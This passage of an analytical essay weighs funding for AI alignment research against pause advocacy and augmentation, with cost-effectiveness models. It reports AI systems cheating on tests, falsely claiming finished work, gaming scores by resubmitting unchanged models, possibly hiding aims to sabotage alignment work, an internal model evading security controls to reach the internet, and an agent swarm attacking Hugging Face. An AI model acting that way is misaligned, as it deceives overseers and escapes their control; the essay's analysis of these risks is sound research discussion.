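| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times |
| 90% | 1.1 times | 1.1 times |

Leike's view fits the top row. He says his team spends very little of its time on decisions that depend on research taste, the sense of what is worth trying. He expects the team would get much more done if AI did all the engineering, even without automating taste. He also thinks agents could partly make up for poor taste by trying many ideas and repeating the most interesting experiments.

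Soares could accept Leike's account of how the team spends its time and still disagree. If a field is missing its central idea, its members may spend 95% of their hours on experiments that bring a solution no closer. Doing those experiments a hundred times as fast wouldn't help much. The model also assumes that people know which work they need to do, which is part of the dispute.

On sycophancy, 98% of the agents used variations of a single approach, which built on a 2023 paper. When Chen and colleagues told agents to submit only ideas that another AI rated as novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64, compared with 36 for the human ideas. The more novel method did worse than the ordinary one in simulated conversations about sycophancy, but its counterpart for power-seeking did much better. The agents can evidently move away from the literature when told to, but an AI's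 novelty rating is weak evidence that they could found a new theory. Thirty runs that started from human ideas did no better than 30 in which the agents chose their own direction.

Carlsmith thinks how easily people can check an idea matters as much as who can come up with it. He sorts research by the kind of evidence available. In some work, the researcher only has to see whether a number went up. Much ordinary science is harder to judge, but experiments and mathematics usually settle disagreements eventually. In what he calls conceptual research, such as philosophy and forecasting the far future, people mostly have to decide whether an argument convinces them, and they have a much worse record of reaching agreement. Both Anthropic studies measured success with a number, so they provide little evidence about the conceptual part of alignment.

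Carlsmith quotes a related complaint from Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says effective altruists have argued for ten years over whether to believe him or Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and have been unable to tell who is right, although both are honest. It isn't obvious that more labour or one more brilliant person would settle that dispute. If funders can't tell which of two leading researchers is right, they may have the same difficulty with two augmented ones. The augmented researchers might be better at judging each other, but funders and developers would still have to decide whether to trust them.

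Carlsmith hopes that experiments can settle more than pessimists expect. He points out that relativity, which Yudkowsky and Soares use as an example of rare insight, made predictions that let people much less able than Einstein confirm it. He suspects that an alignment theory that makes no testable predictions may also be less useful for building a safe system.

Yudkowsky feared that a flood of money would produce bad research, and one participant in an online debate about public funding said it could also crowd out good research. This person argued that average researchers set a field's standards, so people doing useless work might come to outnumber the rest and decide which projects get grants. Others replied that machine learning has grown huge and still makes progress, and that France owes its strength in mathematics partly to its many secure, publicly funded posts. Researchers in those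 fields can check results with experiments and proofs, so the replies are most convincing for the parts of alignment where results can also be checked, and the warning applies more to conceptual work.

### Problems that today's models may not have

The alignment of current models has improved. Leike says he became nervous in early 2025, when heavier use of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) produced models that lied and cheated on tests. By the end of the year, Anthropic's automated audits found far less of this behaviour in its newest models, and he says OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Fairly simple changes to the training data were often enough to bring this improvement. Cases of an AI agent acting against its own users to reach a goal fell almost to zero in these audits.

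Later results are more mixed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) cites AI companies' own figures, among other evidence. When given impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that, as of March, more capable models were also better aligned, but the improvement hadn't kept up with the higher stakes.

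Even a perfect score on today's tests would not show whether researchers can align models that they can't understand. Leike himself says that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because they can read and understand what their models do. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Evan Hubinger, who also works at Anthropic, argued that researchers had mostly not yet encountered the difficulties that first made them worry. He thinks they can probably correct any bad behaviour they can see, but such behaviour may be much harder to see in a more capable model.

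Hubinger is most worried about training an AI to pursue goals in the real world over a long time, for example by running a company. Such training rewards the AI for gathering money and influence. The AI might develop aims of its own and behave well during training only to keep its makers from changing them. In early 2024, he gave this a 20–25% chance of becoming catastrophic. Nearly two years later, it still worried him most because companies had done little such training and so had little evidence about it. By then, he had lowered his estimate of the chance that a model's initial training on text would cause catastrophic misalignment from 5–10% to 1–5%.

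Nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would seize power if it had a real chance. Carlsmith accepts this but thinks experiments can still be useful. Someone who has never handed a friend a knife can still be confident that the friend wouldn't stab them, because they know a lot about how the friend behaves in other situations. The comparison works only if an AI behaves the same way when it has more power, and the AI might also be hiding its aims, which people rarely have to fear from their friends. Carlsmith recognises both difficulties and thinks researchers can reduce them by studying how models behave as tasks become harder and by learning to interpret what happens inside a model.

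Researchers can also create some future problems deliberately on a small scale. Hubinger wants to train models to have a particular flaw and then see which methods find and correct it. Because researchers know what the flaw is, they can tell when a method fails and improve it. He hopes to study long-term goals this way before they cause trouble in ordinary models. Such work weakens the claim that people can learn nothing about AGI until they have built it, though an artificial flaw may not behave like one that arises by itself.

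In their final experiment, Chen and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 to correct all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised the model's alignment score to 65%, close to the 72% that Opus 4.8 reached after Anthropic's full alignment training. But the early version had already received some of that training, and the score covered only the ten failures. Opus 4.8 is far from superintelligent, and Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The paper has a bolder title on Anthropic's blog, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits the words "well-characterized".

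OpenAI doesn't appear to be relying on alignment research alone. A September 2026 essay on its website said that extreme caution was needed and that perhaps nobody was ready for machine intelligence to keep rising rapidly. The company promised to keep working on alignment and to hold back further growth in its models when necessary, but the essay also looked to broader intervention.

### Trusting AI to align AI

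If AI does most alignment research, people have to trust work done by systems whose own alignment is uncertain. An AI with hidden aims could sabotage the research or hold back its best ideas. Carlsmith sees three possible ways to avoid this. The first AIs able to do the work may not have hidden aims, researchers may be able to find and remove them, or people may be able to check the work so thoroughly that the AI's aims matter less. He calls the last option frightening and would use it only briefly, and only for research that people can check well.

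Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that the plan could fail even if no AI has hidden aims. In their account, each generation of AI helps humans judge whether the next is safe, so an error anywhere in the chain could lead people to use a dangerous system. If each judgement independently had a 95% chance of being right, the chance of ten in a row being right would be only about 60%.

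People may also miss an AI's mistakes more easily than a human's. Developers often train models to produce work that human judges approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones those judges don't notice. AI systems may also make errors that no human would make, so reviewers won't know to look for them.

Copies of the same AI are likely to share mistakes, too. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a new system is safe, and each has a 30% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is about six in a million. If all ten rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, and are all wrong when it is, the chance is at least 10%. Anyone who treated the studies as independent would be far too confident. Human scientists also share assumptions, but they have different training and rivals. Augmented humans would therefore be more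 likely than copies of an AI to catch each other's errors, an advantage that Carlsmith's question leaves out.

Leike's main answer is that the first AIs to do alignment research will be about as capable as the people who supervise them. Those people work on alignment themselves, so they should be able to understand what the AI produces. They could then trust it to help with its more capable successors, and improve their safeguards gradually. He also notes that researchers have found ways to measure progress in many parts of alignment, although his colleagues made little progress in 2025 on teaching AI to do tasks that people find hard to judge.

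A reader replied that judgement can't be separated from routine work in this way, because an AI that writes research code makes dozens of small choices about what to measure and which results to report, and nobody can check them all. Chen and colleagues monitored their agents' work and found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. None of the methods they reported came from cheating, but they warn that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

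Carlsmith would begin with the research that people can check most easily and use the results to improve the checking. Researchers could, for example, train an AI on easy tasks, test it on harder ones that experts can still grade, and use the pattern in the results to predict its behaviour on tasks that experts can't grade. Bowkis and colleagues regard this as one of the two most promising approaches, along with splitting a hard judgement into parts that people can assess. They consider both unsolved, because nobody can confirm a prediction about tasks that nobody can grade, and splitting up a judgement doesn't show how to combine answers that depend on each other.

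Capabilities research is easier to automate than alignment research, because developers can see whether a new model performs better or earns more money. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment could fall behind as the remaining failures come to appear only in tasks that take an AI days, which makes each experiment slow. Carlsmith replies that companies will also struggle to judge AI's work in many other sciences, and will spend heavily to solve that problem. He admits that their solutions might come too late or not work for alignment.

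Hubinger thinks people should automate as much alignment research as they can but still work on its hardest problems now. They may have to solve some of those problems to build an AI they can trust with the research. They also need enough experience with the problems to judge the AI's work, and a race between companies might leave the AI too little time to finish. If he is right, funding human alignment researchers stays valuable even as AI does more of the work.

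### Alignment work that makes AI more capable

Some alignment research also helps developers build stronger AI. Wen and colleagues' agents, for example, looked for ways to improve the performance of a model that had learned from poor labels. A method that worked at full scale could help people supervise advanced AI, but also help a company sell a more capable product. If the method brought AGI closer, everyone working on safety would have less time.

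Carlsmith replies that people can put AI to work on safety as soon as it is good enough, without speeding up its development. If they do speed up some tools, he says, they can choose ones that are useful for safety and contribute little to AI in general. He adds that companies already spend so much on capabilities that a safety project will usually speed up their progress only slightly, and a real gain in safety could easily outweigh that.

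The last reply is persuasive only if the gain in safety isn't just as small. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a $1 million grant directly reduces existential risk by 0.5 basis points and that delaying AGI by a year would reduce it by 100. Each day of delay would then reduce risk by about 0.27 basis points, so the grant does more good than harm if it brings AGI forward by less than about 1.8 days. Most small grants would probably pass this test, but one that produced a training method every developer adopted might not.

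Better control over an AI's behaviour can also be misused. Leike says it would be fairly easy to make a malicious version of Claude that was just as capable, because the methods that improve a model's behaviour can also make it worse. A donor can reduce both dangers by favouring work on testing models, finding their hidden aims and understanding what happens inside them, although even this work may help developers somewhat.

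## The case for funding a pause on advanced AI

A pause that works delays AGI, and the added time helps every other plan, whereas alignment research can bring AGI closer if it also makes AI more capable. If governments held AGI back for five years, alignment researchers would have five more years to work, children whose intelligence had been augmented would be five years older when AGI arrived, and officials would have longer to write and test rules.

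People use "pause" to mean different things. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban on building superintelligence. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants companies to go more slowly but says he opposes a pause, by which he means a complete halt. Both proposals count as a pause in the broad sense of an enforced halt or slowdown.

### Time against researchers

The essay *Should you increase AI alignment funding, or increase AI regulation?* compares added time with added researchers in a simple model. Its writers had published an open letter asking for far more alignment funding, and a reader had objected that stopping dangerous AI was a better goal. In simplified form, their model is:

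progress = *T* × √*N* × *P*

*T* is the time left before superintelligence, *N* is the number of trained experts working on alignment, and *P* is their productivity, which depends on how capable AI is at the time. A fuller version adds up √*N* × *P* over the whole period, because *N* and *P* both change. Extra time counts in full because some steps can't start until others finish, while extra people count for less because they can't always divide those steps among themselves and may duplicate each other's work.

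Doubling the number of experts multiplies progress by √2 (about 1.4), doubling the time multiplies it by 2, and doubling both multiplies it by about 2.8. The essay suggests that a pause might double both, because newcomers would have time to become experts. To match that by hiring alone, the field would need eight times as many experts, since √8 is about 2.8. The essay puts AI safety spending at up to $200 million a year, so this would cost up to $1.6 billion a year if the number of experts grew in proportion to spending.

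Time looks more valuable, but the essay argues that it is much harder to get. Doubling it might mean delaying the big AI companies by ten years, which would cost them perhaps $5 trillion, and they would fight the delay. By contrast, $1.6 billion a year is small next to an American military budget of about $800 billion. The essay concludes that people should campaign for both.

A donor wouldn't have to pay the $5 trillion, only for a campaign against companies that stand to lose it. The model can show how much delay the campaign would have to buy. One percent more time adds 1% to progress, while one percent more experts adds about 0.5%. If the field spends $200 million a year, an extra $1 million for alignment adds as much progress as this much extra time:

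0.5 × $1 million ÷ $200 million a year = 0.0025 years, or about 22 hours

On these figures, $1 million reduces existential risk more in pause advocacy than in alignment if it buys more than about a day of expected delay. Raising the chance of a ten-year pause by one in 4,000 would be just enough. This threshold is the same whether superintelligence is three years away or thirty, but it falls to about four hours if alignment spending is now $1 billion a year.

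The essay presents the square root as a guess. Replacing √*N* with *N*ᵃ tests that guess, where a lower *a* means that extra experts add less.

| Value of *a* | Experts needed to match a doubling of time | Delay worth as much as $1 million for alignment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times as many | 44 hours |
| 0.5 (the essay's guess) | 4 times as many | 22 hours |
| 0.25 | 16 times as many | 11 hours |
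| 0.1 | 1,024 times as many | 4 hours |

The top row would be right if alignment needed one missing idea and each researcher had the same small, independent chance of finding it each year. Doubling the number of researchers would then halve the average time to find it. The bottom row is closer to Soares's view that alignment researchers don't stack. AI agents could supply much more labour cheaply, but copies of one model tend to try the same things, so *a* may be lower for them than for people.

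Even in the top row, the break-even delay is under two days, so the square root matters less than other assumptions. Progress on alignment may not lower risk steadily. A little more time could be decisive if researchers were nearly finished, but doubling the time would achieve almost nothing if they needed a thousand times more progress. If researchers could do five times as much work per year with AI systems close to AGI, one added year at that stage would be worth five added now. According to the essay, regulation may slow AI more early on than close to AGI, which would add the less productive years.

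### Donors who chose a pause

Michael Dickens, a donor, compared the two uses of money in *Where I Am Donating in 2024*. He guessed that solving alignment would cost perhaps $100 billion and that the world would spend about $1 billion on it before superintelligence arrived. In his model, a donation to alignment matters only if it takes total spending past the cost of a solution.

Dickens is very unsure of his estimates of cost and spending, and that uncertainty gives alignment grants most of their value. If he were confident in both, the grants would look almost worthless. He guesses that the cost is 100 times the spending. If one standard deviation of uncertainty in that ratio is a factor of 30 in either direction, the world has about a 9% chance of spending enough. If it is a factor of three, the chance is about 1 in 70,000.

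Dickens built a model using numbers he calls made up and found policy donations about three times as cost-effective as alignment donations. Somewhat more pessimistic numbers raised the ratio above a thousand. Alignment donations were more cost-effective if alignment had close to an even chance of succeeding without government action. Dickens admits that he chose policy before building the model and would have changed the model if its result had contradicted that choice. The model therefore shows which beliefs support his choice but adds little evidence that those beliefs are true.

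A year later, in *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), he called pause advocacy the "least-bad plan" and said he didn't expect it to work. He put the chance of AI catastrophe at around 50% and thought that if we survived, it would probably be due to luck. A donor can share this pessimism and still fund pause advocacy, because even a small chance of success may be better than what other funding options offer.

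Dickens also argues for funding a pause on the grounds that the work is neglected. His survey of AI safety for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, which covers 34 areas of work and 77 organisations, lists policy advocacy and communication as neglected. In a later post, *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, Dickens (2026) estimates that capabilities research receives about 100 times as much investment as alignment. That gap supports spending more on either alignment or a pause, though a pause would also slow capabilities research.

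The former neuroscientist who replied to *We have to Upgrade* preferred a pause to augmentation because extending a delay seemed easier than speeding up the biology. This is plausible for reprogenetics, because money can't make children grow up faster. However, a new government can cancel a pause within weeks, whereas a method of raising intelligence would remain available once developed.

### How long it is worth waiting

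A pause has a drawback even if everyone obeys it, because people continue to die of diseases that a safe superintelligence might cure. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) puts the number of deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die.

Bostrom counts only the interests of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Launching it at once would then lengthen the average life if:

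(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Here *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone immediately. The condition holds for any *x* below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom also considers a delay during which safety research lowers the risk, and waiting is then often better. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* give a best delay of about eight months for a starting risk of 20% and 9.4 years for a starting risk of 50%. For many parameter settings, Bostrom favors moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

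Some of his results depend heavily on a single assumption. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by only 1% a year, launching immediately is best in his basic model, because people die faster than the risk falls. If each future year of life counts for 3% less than the one before, the best choice is instead to wait 29 years, because the long lives that superintelligence might bring are then worth much less.

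A donor who wants to reduce existential risk is asking a different question, which Bostrom leaves for later work. He notes that he argued in 2003 that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. Dickens makes the same reply to people who want AI's benefits soon. He argues that getting AI earlier helps only people now alive, while extinction also deprives everyone who would have lived later.

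For this donor, waiting is risky because other dangers, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic, could destroy humanity during a pause. In a 2021 model by Binder, summarised by Bostrom, people should stop waiting once the yearly improvement in safety only matches the yearly risk from everything else. Suppose AI risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, while other dangers carry a 0.2% yearly risk of extinction, which a safe superintelligence would end. Waiting another year lowers AI risk by 2 percentage points. It also reduces the 80% chance of a safe launch by 0.2% of its value, or 0.16 points, so waiting is clearly better.

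The first row of the table gives Bostrom's results. He treats an average of 40 remaining years of life as a 2.5% yearly chance of dying. The other rows apply the same method to humanity's survival, using invented background risks. In every row, AI risk falls by a tenth each year.

| Cost of each year of waiting | Best delay if AI risk starts at 20% | Best delay if AI risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
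| 2.5% chance of dying, for people alive today | 8 months | 9 years |
| 1% chance of extinction from other causes | 8 years | 17 years |
| 0.2% chance of extinction from other causes | 22 years | 31 years |
| 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes | 29 years | 38 years |

Someone who cares mainly about humanity's survival should therefore accept a much longer pause than someone who counts only people alive today. All these delays assume that safety research keeps making progress. If it made no progress, the best delay in every row would be zero, because a pause would leave the risk from AI unchanged while adding other dangers.

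Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) gives a more general argument against slowing technology. If the yearly risk of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is, and humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage to reach a safe one, then faster progress shortens the dangerous stage and so lowers the total risk. A risk of 0.5% a year, for example, would add up to about 18% over 40 years but about 10% over 20. They add that richer societies are willing to give up more consumption for safety, which could make risk fall as technology advances.

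This argument is only a limited objection to a pause on AI. Trammell and Aschenbrenner model faster progress in all technologies together, but note that people can often speed up or delay a particular one. A pause would slow AI while research on vaccines continued. They also distinguish the risk of staying at a dangerous level of technology from the risk of moving to a new level, and find that faster growth could raise or lower the latter. Delaying AGI would lower the risk from building it if preparation improves the odds, but not if building it is a single gamble with fixed odds.

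### Rivals, spare chips and wasted years

A country or company that pauses alone may lose its lead to a less careful rival. Dickens thinks people exaggerate this danger. He argues that if alignment is hard, everyone dies no matter who builds superintelligence first, and that a fully aligned AI would refuse to help its maker seize power. In his view, then, it matters who wins only if alignment is easy and the AI would obey a maker who wanted to take over the world. He leaves out the possibility that alignment is hard but achievable, and that a careful developer would be more likely to succeed than a careless one.

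International agreement would remove much of the problem. Dickens points out that treaties worked fairly well for nuclear weapons, but an expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks slowing the AI race could be even harder to negotiate than the Cold War arms treaties. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible, before any agreement, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to reach a deal. Under Lifland's plan, if China's government insisted on racing anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

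Campaigning could speed up the race to build AGI if it convinced people of AI's power but not of its danger. A participant in the discussion of *We have to Upgrade* feared that warnings about AGI would persuade governments that it was close and that whoever built it first would control the world.

Some people worry that computing power would build up unused during a pause. If the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, then after a six-year pause companies could train a model with eight times as much computing power for the same money. AI might then advance suddenly, leaving little time for anyone to adapt. Dickens replies that a pause would reduce demand for chips and so slow their improvement. He also cites a report by the research group AI Impacts, which looked at similar build-ups in other industries and found none like the one people fear in AI. Governments could also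 limit chip production, although this would add to the cost of the pause.

wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, has the opposite fear. In this view, rapid progress depends on investment, investors take fright easily, and a pause would probably turn into a long "AI winter" from which the field would struggle to restart. For wolajacy, never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. These two objections largely undermine each other, because a huge stock of unused chips would build up only if somebody kept paying for them.

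Even a pause that holds may achieve little if researchers don't know what to do with the time. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that this is why slowing down made little sense in 2023. Models then couldn't deceive people significantly or act coherently as agents, and he compares using them to study alignment with studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks the models available in September 2026 are far more informative, and that one or two extra years, used well, could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

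One participant in an online debate about alignment funding expected governments to waste most of any money they spent on AI safety, because nobody yet knew which technical problems would matter. The same person thought extending the last three years before AGI was a safe bet, since researchers should have a better idea by then of what they need. This reasoning, like the productivity term in the time-and-experts model, favors a late pause. But nobody knows when the last three years will begin, and governments need time to negotiate and verify an agreement. A donor might therefore fund work now to make a pause possible, even if the pause itself would do the most good later.

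### The politics of a pause in 2026

*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026) is a statement signed by 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies. They wrote that companies may be close to automating AI research, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop technical and governance tools for controlling the pace of AI development, but they didn't ask for a pause itself. One signatory added that a pause would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

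Amodei's September essay was more direct. He gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. His plan had three steps:

1. Companies would give outside evaluators nearly the same access as employees.
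2. Companies and governments in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI progress.
3. Those governments would seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify it.

Anthropic adopted the first step on its own. Later that month, President Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that no law enforces. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) says the accord recommends similar steps for the whole industry.

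OpenAI also paused training and evaluation of most of its capable models in September, after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet without permission. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that OpenAI said it lost ground to competitors because of the pause. A leading company can evidently pause without a law requiring it to, but doing so gives its rivals an advantage.

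On 30 November, Amodei proposed that Congress bar companies, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a much more capable new model to improve later ones. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he would allow safety work during this wait. Under his proposal, regulators could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he didn't say where the thresholds should be. But he called a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

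Anthropic voluntarily delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks and, on the same day, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. The Business Times' *'Beyond our control'* quotes Amodei calling the six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hours later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability.

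Lifland has estimated how long such measures would delay AI progress, assuming that the legal waiting period began in January 2027 and covered every improvement to a model. The waiting period would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. The 14-day version, if it lasted throughout this period of rapid progress, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. Anthropic's postponed training run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. These are median results from a very uncertain model.

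In the time-and-experts model, $1 million for alignment research is worth as much as 22 hours of delay, so a two-month delay would be worth about as much as $65 million for alignment research. A $10 million campaign would therefore match alignment grants of the same size if it raised the chance of a law that caused this delay by about 15 percentage points. This comparison assumes that researchers use the extra time as productively as the time they would have had anyway.

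Lifland thinks such measures fall far short of what is needed. He expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, much longer than the American lead over China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence and encouraging others to do the same, while setting a safety standard that is far too low.

The US and Chinese governments have begun talks on AI. In September, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the first meeting would take place by November. On 10 November, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel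 for warning each other of serious incidents. The agenda Bessent described included no limits on development. The talks could make it easier to negotiate limits later, but Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

The chances of a law in the United States have improved, which The Business Times attributes to large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern. However, the three bills that Amodei supported in his November essay would tighten export controls on chips and other advanced technology. They might help preserve an American lead, which would give American companies more room to slow down, but they wouldn't slow those companies directly.

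### What a grant would pay for

A donor could pay for advocacy, treaty design or verification methods. Some advocacy groups are very small. PauseAI US, which organises protests and letters to Congress, has had three staff and a yearly budget of about $440,000, so $1 million would fund its current work for more than two years. A member of the European Parliament told PauseAI campaigners that she agreed with them but couldn't act without public support. If many legislators are in her position, campaigns that mobilise voters may achieve more than another policy paper.

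Dickens reviewed the evidence on protests and became fairly confident that peaceful demonstrations help, but the best studies covered nationwide protests, and he found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's. He thinks PauseAI's letter-writing campaigns may be its most valuable work. He also likes ControlAI, which has persuaded British politicians to support its statement on AI risk and now works in the United States. These endorsements show that legislators will listen, but a politician can sign a statement without voting for a costly law.

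Treaty design means deciding what an agreement would forbid, who would enforce it and how it would end. MIRI's technical governance team does this work and planned to expand in 2026. Dickens generally prefers advocacy to policy research, but he makes a partial exception for MIRI because the team starts from what would prevent extinction and works out what governments would have to do first. A finished draft treaty has little effect while governments aren't interested, but it could quickly become valuable after a serious accident, when officials might otherwise turn to whatever proposal was available.

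Verification lets each side check that the others are keeping an agreement. For companies, this could mean the embedded evaluators that Amodei proposes. For rival countries, it requires ways to monitor large training runs without exposing trade or military secrets. Better methods could make a treaty easier to enforce, and also easier to sign, because governments would have less reason to fear cheating. The same methods would be useful for a modest slowdown, so a donor who thinks a complete halt is unlikely may still want to fund them.

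The effect of this work is hard to measure because a pause may come suddenly after years without visible progress. Suppose a $1 million grant raises the chance of a ten-year pause from 5% to 5.1%. That is an expected delay of 3.7 days, about four times the break-even figure in the time-and-experts model. But the grant would change whether the pause happened in only one case out of 1,000, and nobody could tell which one. Donors can count bills or signatures instead, but a group can produce many of both without bringing a pause closer.

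Events may also matter more than campaigns. Amodei gave two reasons for wanting a slowdown, and neither was the work of an advocacy group, although his title echoes the employees' letter of July. Campaigners may have influenced how people reacted to the attack on Hugging Face, or the reaction might have been the same without them. Dickens warns that bad policy work can backfire, so a grant could also do harm, which would be just as hard to detect. Anyone who funds a pause has to rely mostly on their own estimate of how much a grant changes the odds, and that estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

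## How AI timelines change the value of faster augmentation

Extra money for augmentation mostly makes it arrive sooner, so the value of that money depends on how likely AGI is to arrive between the date augmentation would be ready with the money and the date it would be ready without it. A single best guess at the date of AGI isn't enough to work out that probability.

*The benefit of intervening sooner* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) presents a small model of this idea. It assumes that somebody has a plan for reaching an exit, and estimates how much risk the world avoids if the plan starts some years earlier.

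### The years between two finishing dates

The plan works only if it finishes before AGI ruin, the point at which an unaligned AGI destroys humanity or its prospects. Suppose the plan takes exactly 40 years. Starting it in year 5 instead of year 10 would move its finish from year 50 to year 45. The earlier start prevents ruin only if ruin would otherwise have come between years 45 and 50, so the gain is the probability of ruin in that interval. Starting earlier makes no difference if ruin would come in year 30, before either version finishes, or in year 60, after both have.

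Nobody knows how long such a plan would take, so Benson-Tilsen averages over the possible durations:

gain = ∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the earlier and later starting dates, in years from now, *f*(*t*) is the probability density of the plan taking *t* years, and *F*(*x*) is the probability that ruin has happened by year *x*. The integral covers every possible duration. If ruin had a 1% chance of happening in each of the next 100 years, starting five years sooner would make the bracket equal 5% for any plan that finished within the century, and would remove almost 5 percentage points of risk overall.

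The formula becomes simpler if the hazard rate is constant. The hazard rate, *p*, is the probability that ruin happens in the next year, given that it hasn't happened yet. The chance of reaching year *x* safely is then (1 − *p*)ˣ, which also equals e^(−λ*x*) if λ = −ln(1 − *p*). The bracket becomes e^(−λ(*t* + *s*₁)) − e^(−λ(*t* + *s*₂)), and the part that depends on *t* separates from the part that depends on the starting dates:

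gain = (e^(−λ*s*₁) − e^(−λ*s*₂)) × E[e^(−λ*T*)]

*T* is the plan's duration, and E means the average over the possible values of *T*. The first factor is the chance of ruin between the two starting dates. The second is the chance of getting through another *T* years without ruin.

In Benson-Tilsen's main example, the plan starts when a method of augmentation becomes available. Nothing useful happens for 20 years, roughly the time the children need to grow up. The augmented people then solve alignment in ten research stages, one after another, each taking two years on average. The whole plan therefore takes about 40 years, and for this pattern of stages the second factor is:

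E[e^(−λ*T*)] = e^(−20λ) ÷ (1 + 2λ)¹⁰

At a hazard of 5% a year, λ is about 0.0513. The chance of ruin between years 5 and 10 is 0.774 − 0.599, or 0.175. The second factor is 0.358 × 0.377, or 0.135. Their product is 0.024, so having the method in 5 years instead of 10 gives a gain of 2.4 percentage points.

The table repeats the calculation for other hazards.

| Hazard per year | Median time until ruin | Chance the plan finishes in time if the method is ready in 5 years | Gain over a method ready in 10 years |
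|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 64% | 3.1 points |
| 2% | 34 years | 41% | 3.9 points |
| 3% | 23 years | 26% | 3.7 points |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 2.4 points |
| 10% | 7 years | 1% | 0.43 points |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.006 points |

The gain is largest at a hazard of about 2%. Below that, little is likely to go wrong in any five years, so finishing five years sooner matters less. Above it, humanity is increasingly unlikely to survive until the plan is complete. Between hazards of 5% and 20%, the gain falls by a factor of almost 400, a far larger change than any plausible error in the length of a research stage would cause.

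A gain of 2.4 percentage points (240 basis points) is large by the standards of this debate, but it assumes a five-year speed-up, which may be expensive or impossible to buy. Benson-Tilsen himself notes that people may doubt whether anyone could speed up such a plan by 5 or 10 years. The later dollar comparison will need an estimate of what a year of speed-up would cost.

### What a pause does to the gain

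A lasting pause that cut the hazard from 10% a year to 2% would raise the gain from faster augmentation about ninefold, from 0.43 percentage points to 3.9. Faster augmentation would also make the pause more valuable. The pause would raise the chance of lasting until an exit from 0.6% to 37% if a method were ready in 10 years, and from about 1% to 41% if it were ready in 5. At these hazards, a pause and augmentation are what economists call complements, because having more of one makes the other more valuable.

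Even if a donor thinks a pause is unlikely, the possibility of one can account for much of augmentation's expected value. Suppose the hazard is 10% and a pause has a one-in-ten chance of cutting it to 2%. The expected gain from the five-year speed-up is then 0.9 × 0.43 + 0.1 × 3.9, or about 0.78 points, and about half of that comes from the case where the pause succeeds.

Temporary pauses help too. If governments stopped AGI research completely for ten years while work on augmentation continued, and the hazard then returned to 10%, the gain would be about 1.2 points. After a complete 20-year halt, it would be 3.6 points.

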